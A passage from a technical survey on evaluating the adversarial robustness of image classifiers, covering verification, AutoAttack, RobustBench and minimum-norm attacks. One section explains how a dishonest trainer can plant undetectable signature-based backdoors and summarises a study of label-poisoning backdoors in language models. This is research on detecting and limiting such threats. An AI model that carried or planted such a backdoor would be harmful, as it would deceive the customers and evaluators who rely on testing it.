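Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of three conditions is true. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

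y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the sum can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

The published proof has a gap because network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allows 0.5. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the proof and shows that the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

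### Comparing attacks with the exact answer

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how close a good attack comes to the true minimum distortion. They used a network with three layers of 24 neurons that classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly. For each of ten images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases.

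For each case, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack, supplied a first adversarial example. The Reluplex verifier then checked whether any smaller change would also cause a misclassification, and a binary search found the size of the smallest such change to within 0.001. The table covers only the cases that finished before the time limit.

| Network and norm | Cases finished | Attack's average distance | True average minimum | Average gap |
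|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Some misses were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true minimum, the attack found it, but taking random steps before the descent did not help much. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD runs from many random starts end at similar losses. This is limited evidence that the runs have found the best solution, since they can all miss the same better one.

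The same experiment tested adversarial training as a defence. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks under l-infinity, it raised the average true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change this result for that network and those cases. But in 7 of the 35, the adversarially trained network had a smaller minimum than the ordinary one.

The gap between the distance an attack finds and the true minimum affects robust accuracy only when the true minimum is within ε and the attack's result is outside it. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on networks with 4,804 ReLUs, each trained for a different perturbation size. They obtained a definite answer for every image in the handwritten digit test set.

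| ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

None of these networks contained tricks to disturb the gradient, yet at ε = 0.4 PGD missed an adversarial example on almost one image in ten. It missed most often on images where the smallest adversarial change was only just within ε. Those images have few adversarial examples within ε, so a random start is less likely to lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that somebody could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside ε, which would make it look robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't.

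For most large networks, nobody can calculate the smallest input change that causes an error, so studies of attacks on them use the smallest change found by a pool of attacks.

### Enclosing the true value

A verifier is useful even if it can't reach a conclusion for every image. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where the input x lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, so it puts their sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. If an error requires an output above 2.5, interval arithmetic proves that no error is possible. It can't prove this when the threshold is 1.5, even though no error is possible then either.

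Researchers call verifiers that rely on such approximations incomplete, because they fail to certify some images that are robust. Their certificates still give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which evaluators can compare with the upper bound from the attack.

In the earlier example, 520 of 1,000 test images remain correctly classified after an attack. If a verifier certifies 430 of those, the true robust accuracy on these images is between 43% and 52%. A stronger attack that breaks 60 of the 90 undecided images lowers the upper bound to 46%. Certifying 20 more images then raises the lower bound to 45%, leaving ten undecided. The reported 46% is now at most one percentage point above the true robust accuracy, which attacks alone could not have shown.

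The width of the interval depends heavily on the network. Tjeng and colleagues could only narrow the robust accuracy of one network with 500 ReLUs to between 69.19% and 85.64%, because their solver often ran out of time. For a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to certify, they narrowed robust accuracy at 8/255 to between 22.40% and 22.71%, but that network classified only 27.07% of unaltered pictures correctly.

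### What verifiers can do now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools on shared benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won. It replaces each undecided ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds and carries these through the network on a graphics processor. It then tightens the bounds by gradient ascent.

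If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, for example one with a unit on and one with it off. In the small network above, splitting the inputs at x = 0 makes one of the two terms zero in each half, which lowers the bound from 2 to the correct value of 1. For smaller networks, the tool also uses on/off variables like those of Tjeng and colleagues.

The tool supports convolutional networks and transformers as well as simple ReLU networks, and it was entered in every benchmark. But the ranking doesn't show how large a network it can fully verify, because the best tool on each benchmark scores 100 however few problems it solves, and whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the properties and time limits. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems.

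The competition also shows that exact answers have limits. Verifiers usually use exact arithmetic to analyze networks, but computers round numbers when they run them. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking adversarial examples, so one tool could correctly prove that no example existed while another got credit for finding one.

Since 2026, an input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the example as evidence against another tool's proof. An example very close to the boundary may still be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

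The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports an error must produce a working example of it. A tool that wrongly reports a proof of robustness loses 150 points if a competing tool finds such an example, but otherwise the mistake may go unnoticed.

### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't need a verifier, so it also works on large networks. The test keeps all of the defended network except the last layer and gives the modified network a new two-class task on which it is certain to be vulnerable.

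The evaluator takes one unaltered image and generates random variations of it, usually 999, that are well within the allowed perturbation size. The evaluator then adds one more exactly at the limit. If the limit is 8/255, every colour value in that variation is 8 higher or lower than in the original. The evaluator runs all of these images through the defended network and records the inputs to the last layer.

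The evaluator then trains a new last layer to put the original image and the 999 small variations in class 0 and the image at the limit in class 1. If the layer can't separate the two classes perfectly, the evaluator skips the original image. Otherwise the modified network classifies the original as 0 and an allowed variation of it as 1, so that variation is an adversarial example by construction.

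The evaluator runs the attack from the original evaluation, with the same settings, against the modified network. This network keeps any mechanism in its earlier layers that hid gradients in the original. Because the modified network is known not to be robust, the attack must have missed an adversarial example if it fails. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

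Even a good attack may miss the planted example if the new boundary lies so close to the planted image that very few adversarial examples exist. If the boundary lies further away, random guessing may find one. The evaluator should therefore start with a hard version of the test and make it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then check that random search does much worse on the same version. An attack that doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version has failed the test. Someone who wants an attack to pass can make the test too easy, so a score means little unless the success rate of random search is reported beside it.

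Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted image passes the detector and the attack has to find an undetected example. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck. In the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects.

### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Stronger attacks had already broken eleven of the defences, and the team broke the other two. All thirteen original evaluations had therefore overstated robustness.

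| Attack | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| From the original evaluation | 2 | 11 |
| Stronger attack from a re-test | 9 | 4 |

Sarkar and colleagues proposed one of the two defences that nobody had broken before. Their attack found the planted example on only 4% of images because a coding error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the statistics frozen and the number of PGD steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The same attack cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

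The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Their attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. In both cases the test gave a low score before the defence was broken, which is better evidence for the test than success on defences already known to be weak.

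The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of from the true label. If the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the prediction. The modified network always classifies the original image correctly, so the test can't expose this mistake. In the other evaluation, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random search found them more than 75% of the time.

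Four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted, which may mean that even stronger attacks exist. For one defence, robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoPGD and 0.71% under FAB, a minimum-norm attack. As the planted examples became harder to find, PGD and AutoPGD succeeded less often, but FAB kept finding all of them. The test score therefore identified the strongest attack without using the robust accuracies.

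Passing the test shows only that the attack can find one kind of adversarial example behind the defence's main layers. Those in the original network may be harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues say passing is necessary for a sound evaluation but don't claim it is sufficient. They also expect defences without an ordinary last layer to need their own version of the test, which may be impossible to build for some designs.

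The test caught eleven of thirteen evaluations known to be wrong, but that is little evidence of how often it would fail a sound one. The nine passes by stronger attacks are reassuring, although the evaluators had adjusted the difficulty for each defence. Still, the test catches subtler faults than the older check of removing the limit on the perturbation, which only a badly broken attack fails.

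### Adversarial examples that no efficient test can find

Zimmermann and colleagues plant their examples at random, where a good attack has a fair chance of finding them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to hide them. In this paper, a customer, such as a bank, pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can calculate a slight change to any input that makes the model label it differently.

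The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues give one way to add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The modified model checks each input for a valid signature, which can sit in small details such as the last digits of a loan amount, and changes its answer if it finds one. Provided that nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only query the model can't find an input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover testers who can read the model's parameters.

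Their other constructions withstand white-box testing, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random units. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer cannot detect the backdoor even with access to the data, the finished model and those random numbers. The proof for the Fourier method assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the ReLU network assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. Cryptographers widely accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

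Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an undetectable backdoor exists for it. The honest classifier has a true robust accuracy of 100%, while the backdoored one has 0%, because every input to it has an adversarial example. An efficient evaluation that reliably gave them different scores would detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption. Any efficient evaluation must therefore give almost the same result for both, no matter how many attacks it combines.

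The same limit applies to certification. A sound verifier can never certify the backdoored classifier, because that classifier isn't robust. An efficient sound verifier that regularly certified the honest classifier would therefore again distinguish the two. So for a training method that allows such a backdoor, no efficient sound verifier can regularly certify even the honest models. A complete verifier with unlimited time would still find the hidden examples, and any valid certificate it issues holds no matter who trained the network.

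Evaluators therefore cannot use an attack to rule out a backdoor in a model from a supplier they don't trust. This does not mean that honestly trained models contain examples this well hidden, or that better attacks are pointless. The failed evaluations of published defences resulted from ordinary mistakes, which ordinary attacks exposed. No one has shown that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for the training methods behind today's large networks.

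Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling the training process instead of relying on tests afterwards. The customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company trained the model as agreed. The signature backdoor can survive a little further training by the customer. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the customer knows how large the hidden changes can be.

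The limit also depends on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can insert a secret rule only through the labels of the training data. If training on those labels can teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

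Kaneko found this pattern in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret rule was easy, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. Kaneko's defender also starts with examples that trigger the backdoor, which an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have.

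## Comparing attacks at one fixed perturbation size

Evaluators can rank attacks even when they don't know a network's true robust accuracy. They run each attack on the same network and images at the same perturbation size. Each result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the attack with the lowest result gives the closest estimate.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared attacks at a fixed perturbation size to build and test AutoAttack. They started from PGD, whose result depends heavily on the step size and loss the evaluator chooses.

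### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD keeps jumping over the points with the highest loss if its step is too large, and ends before it has made much progress if the step is too small. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust networks, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results in the end. Running PGD for 1,000 steps is therefore not enough to show that an attack was strong.

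Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, changes the step size η as it runs, and the evaluator sets only the number of steps. Each step has two parts. The first is an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point z, and the second mixes that step with the previous one:

z(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + η · sign(∇L(x(k))) ]

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + 0.75 · (z(k+1) − x(k)) + 0.25 · (x(k) − x(k−1)) ]

The last term is the momentum. Suppose a colour value was 100 in the original image, ε is 8 and η is 16. The last step raised the value from 100 to 104, but the gradient now points down. Plain PGD would move it to 88, and the projection would bring it back up to 92. With momentum, it becomes 104 − 9 + 1 = 96. The steps are very large at first, and the momentum keeps some of the earlier direction.

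APGD starts with a step size of η = 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so the early steps explore widely. At fixed checkpoints (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run), it halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if η was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss for η to stay the same. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far.

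### Why cross-entropy can mislead an attack

Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities that the model computes from them. For an image with correct class y, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so both terms are close to 0. Under the l-infinity norm, the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can still use a tiny one. However, these numbers are usually stored in single precision, which rounds anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, and a zero gradient has no sign for the attack to follow.

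The invented example below has three classes, and the first is correct. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the model's decisions, but it removes the cross-entropy gradient. The last row gives the loss that Croce and Hein proposed as an alternative to cross-entropy.

| | Logits (12, 1, 0) | Logits (120, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | first | first |
| Probability of the second class | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, stored as 0 |
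| Cross-entropy gradient | small but usable | exactly 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.917 | −0.917 |

This happens in published models. In a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Croce and Hein made plain PGD far more effective against it by dividing the logits by a constant. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and to 41.16% under APGD with the new loss.

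Cross-entropy can also rise a lot without changing the predicted class. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that some failed attempts raised the loss as much as successful ones, or more. In the ten failures with the largest rise, probability had spread over many classes, with none dominating. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.19 and the nine others have 0.09 each, the cross-entropy is 1.66 but the model is still right. If the correct class has 0.45 and another class has 0.50, the model is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.80.

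Xia and colleagues divide the error of an evaluation into three parts. The first comes from the norm limit, which excludes many changes that people would not notice. The second comes from the loss, and the third from the optimiser's failure to maximise it. They think the error from the loss may be the only one that evaluators can remove completely. APGD's step rule reduces the optimiser's error, but no attack that respects the norm limit can reduce the error from that limit.

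### The DLR loss

An older alternative, from the Carlini-Wagner attack, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the model makes an error, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides it by another difference:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit cancels out in both differences, and multiplying every logit by a constant cancels out in the ratio. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the model is wrong. The denominator also favours points where the second-highest logit is close to the highest and the third is well below them, which counters the spreading that Xia and colleagues observed.

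A targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of a chosen class t and changes the denominator to z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and t ranked third, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein compared the step rules and the losses on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy. Its middle column shows PGD with momentum and a fixed step of ε/4, which was most often the strongest of the fixed-step versions.

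| Loss | PGD, fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The new step rule lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 4.4 points for PGD and 5.5 for APGD, so on these models the loss mattered more than the step rule. The Carlini-Wagner loss did almost as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

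The averages slightly understate how well PGD can perform, since an evaluator could tune it for each model. Croce and Hein therefore also compared APGD with the best of six PGD versions for each model. APGD still did better on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. It did worse mainly on defences that obscure the gradient.

### FAB and Square Attack

Two versions of APGD can fail for the same reason, so Croce and Hein added two attacks that work differently. One is their own minimum-norm attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a rival as flat near the current image. The distance to a flat boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the size of that gap's gradient, so FAB can jump there without a step size. It finds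 the boundary points nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the change small. Once across the boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats these steps to find a smaller change. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the attack, because it multiplies the gap and its gradient by the same factor.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search and needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each moved by ε up or down in every colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to ε above or below the original values, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. Over the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows, the squares on a CIFAR-10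 picture shrink from 29 pixels a side to 4. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images through small filters that slide across the picture. On ImageNet networks, their attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind.

### What AutoAttack did to published results

AutoAttack runs APGD on cross-entropy, then APGD on the targeted DLR loss against nine rival classes in turn, then FAB against nine rival classes, then Square Attack. Each gradient run has 100 steps, and the settings are the same for every deterministic model. AutoAttack uses the targeted form of FAB because the original computes a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

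Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from papers at leading conferences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure. The median drop was about 4 points, but 13 models lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image.

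The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models under the names of their inventors. All the figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
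| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first model, a variant of adversarial training, the attacks roughly agree. Each of the other models withstands at least one attack that works well elsewhere. The cross-entropy attack barely affects the network by Pang and colleagues, although DLR and FAB break it completely. FAB finds no adversarial examples on the last model. APGD with DLR is the most dependable of the four attacks. On every model it is less than 12 points worse than the best single attack, whereas each of the other attacks is at least 59 points worse on some model.

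AutoAttack also lowered all nine published figures for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points. On these defences, Croce and Hein used EOT with 20 draws per gradient. They left out FAB because it is a minimum-norm attack, and randomness easily undoes the examples such an attack finds.

AutoAttack's own figures may still be too high. One network trained on handwritten digits allows an independent check, because its accuracy under attack has a certified lower bound of 93.32%. The published figure was 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points above the true value. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small problem and a network trained to be easy to certify.

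### Why robust models cost more to test

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones did not break. It uses at most about 200 passes on an image that the first attack breaks, and about 9,700 on an image that no attack breaks, including 5,000 for Square Attack.

The timings that Croce and colleagues published for RobustBench fit this. Besides the network with 78.80% robust accuracy that took 15.1 hours, they timed one of the same design with 62.82%, which took 11.8 hours. The first network's robust accuracy was 25% higher and its running time 28% higher. (The two runs used different norms, so the match may be partly luck.)

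Much of this time is wasted on an ordinary adversarially trained model. For the network by Carmon and colleagues, APGD with DLR alone left 59.54% of images correctly classified and the full set of attacks left 59.53%, so the other three attacks together broke one more image in 10,000. FAB and Square Attack can use 7,700 passes on each of the roughly 5,950 surviving images, or 46 million passes, to find at most that one. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, however, Square Attack was the one that exposed the defence, and an evaluator can't know beforehand which kind of model they are testing.

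### RobustBench and its warning flag

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers test each submission themselves instead of relying on the submitters' figures. They also list any lower accuracy found by another attack, so an entry's listed accuracy can fall after it appears. By October 2021 the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations. The best CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation size of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack alone, and adding another gradient attack lowered this to 66.56%. The top entries still used variants of adversarial training.

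*VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness, but criticises it for listing only robust models. Readers therefore can't see how much ordinary accuracy each network lost in becoming robust. *VanillaBench* reports that this loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes.

To enter, a model must have useful gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust, and that no standard test works well on all of them.

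The network by Xiao and colleagues meets the rules, but AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. The network keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, so its output changes in jumps and the gradient is a poor guide. Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points beyond what the gradient attacks had achieved. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a warning sign. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of a single run, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

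AutoAttack now automatically issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable. In 2021, only the network by Xiao and colleagues had this mark.

The flag can give both false positives and false negatives. In Croce and Hein's tests on handwritten digits, Square Attack beat every gradient attack on eight of nine models. One of the eight was the well-studied network by Mądry and colleagues, where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56% and the best gradient attack reduced it to 90.57%. A warning on such a model doesn't necessarily mean that its gradients are obscured. The more serious problem is that a defence that stops all four attacks sets off no warning, because the flag depends on Square Attack succeeding.

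### Getting a strong result for less computation

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation in two ways, by improving the attack itself and by choosing more carefully where to use it. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) improves the attack by replacing its random starting direction with one fitted to the model under test. The fitted direction gave a stronger attack than a uniformly random one in every comparison. The method also keeps statistics during the run and stops attacking images that seem too hard to break, which reduces the number of iterations.

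Both parts can be added to existing attacks, and both improved the attacks tested. However, images dropped under the discarding rule count as robust, so dropping them too early overstates the model's robustness, as running too few steps does.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much a quick attack can miss. They tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top, on 994 images at an l2 limit of 0.25. Running PGD on the whole set took 2.15 GPU hours with 10 steps and 41.03 GPU hours with 200 steps. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps but 8.4% after 200. The figure for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2 points.

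The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Huang and colleagues found that a quantity they call drift, measured in the same short run, was a much better predictor. For each image, they record how much a single step and the 10-step attack each reduce the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Drift is the difference between these two reductions, divided by the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicts for one step.

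Suppose the lead is 6 and the gradient predicts that one step will remove 4. The step actually removes 3, and ten steps remove 5. The attack fails, leaving a lead of 1, and the image's drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. Large drift means that the attack kept reducing the lead after its first step, so more steps may well reduce it further. Across the 42 networks, the median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss, although the uncertainty interval ran from 0.423 to 0.945.

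An evaluator could use drift to decide which models get the long attack. Seventeen of the networks lost at least 20 points under that attack. If there had been time to run it on only 11 networks, the 11 with the highest drift would all have been among those 17. Choosing by survival rate would have found five, hardly better than the four or five expected by chance. If all the networks take about the same time to test, running the short test on every network and the long attack on 11 takes about 13 hours instead of 41. Six fragile networks would still have been missed, so drift is useful for setting priorities but can't replace the long attack.

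### How far to trust a fixed test

Supporters of a standard test argue that results are comparable only if every model faces the same attack, run by someone other than the model's inventor. Results on published models strongly support this view. AutoAttack improved on the original evaluation in 48 of 49 cases without being adapted to any defence. An earlier project, RobustML, relied only on volunteers to attack each listed defence with whatever method suited that defence. Croce and colleagues report that these evaluations were too infrequent to keep the list up to date.

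The main objection is that a defence can pass a fixed test simply because the test wasn't designed for it. When Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, no single attack would have worked on all of them. AutoAttack also did much worse than PGD with EOT against diffusion purifiers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the best that known attacks could achieve, and doesn't let users choose between a quick, rough answer and a slower, more accurate one. They propose sets of attacks with adjustable computing time, which they compare with AutoAttack over the whole robustness curve.

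These positions are closer than they look. RobustBench's entry rules exclude diffusion purifiers and most other defences that AutoAttack is known to evaluate poorly, and Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on the defences they accept. They admit that the rules could discourage research on the excluded ideas. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and never claimed it was the ultimate attack. So a low score is enough to show that a defence is not robust, and a high score for a deterministic, adversarially trained network is probably close to its true robustness. For a defence that works in a new way, a high score shows only that it is worth attacking more thoroughly.

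Researchers don't always read results this way. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) presents a network of coupled oscillating units that start in random states. It never trains on adversarial examples, so it would take much less compute to build than the leading models. The paper reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, with 20 draws per gradient, and compares this with 71.29% for DiffPure under the same protocol. But Lee and Kim had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% at that limit using PGD with EOT, though possibly with a different classifier. Beating DiffPure's AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Habibi and colleagues also ran more informative checks, using PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack alone and transfer attacks, but these are all general-purpose attacks.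 The next test should be an attack designed for the oscillating units.

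## Comparing attacks across all perturbation sizes at a set cost

Unlike AutoAttack, a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve in one run, because for each image it returns the size of the smallest change it found that makes the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images for which that size is larger than ε.

Suppose the attack returns perturbation sizes of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 for five images, in units of 1/255, where 0 means the model misclassified the image before any change. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 0% from 14/255 upwards.

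Older minimum-norm attacks needed a lot of computation to produce the full curve. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. It searches for the right weight separately for each image, rerunning the whole attack for each weight it tries.

### Fast Minimum-Norm, step by step

Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), is essentially PGD with a changing limit on perturbation size. It starts from the unaltered image and alternates between updating the limit and updating the image.

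The correct class's lead, L, is its logit minus the highest other logit, so L is negative when the model is wrong. Each iteration computes L and its gradient with one forward and one backward pass, then sets the radius ε, the largest perturbation currently allowed.

| Current image | New radius |
|---|---|
| correctly classified, no error found so far | ‖δ‖ + L / ‖∇L‖* |
| correctly classified, error found earlier | ε · (1 + γ) |
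| misclassified | ε · (1 − γ), or the smallest successful size so far if that is lower |

The formula in the top row estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the boundary as flat, as FAB does. The star marks the dual norm, which under an l-infinity limit is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the correct class leads by 3 and this sum is 100, changing every colour value by about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, should remove the lead.

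The attack then takes a step that lowers L:

δ ← Π[ δ − α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ ]

Dividing by the gradient's length makes the step size depend only on α. The projection Π brings the change back within the new radius and the colours back within their valid range.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the attack has found an error with a change of 0.040. The radius shrinks to 0.038. If the image is still misclassified, the radius shrinks again, to 0.0361. If the model then classifies the image correctly, the radius grows to 0.0379. The image keeps crossing the decision boundary in this way, and the attack records the smallest change that worked.

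To make these swings die out, both γ and the step size α decay along half a cosine wave. At step k of K,

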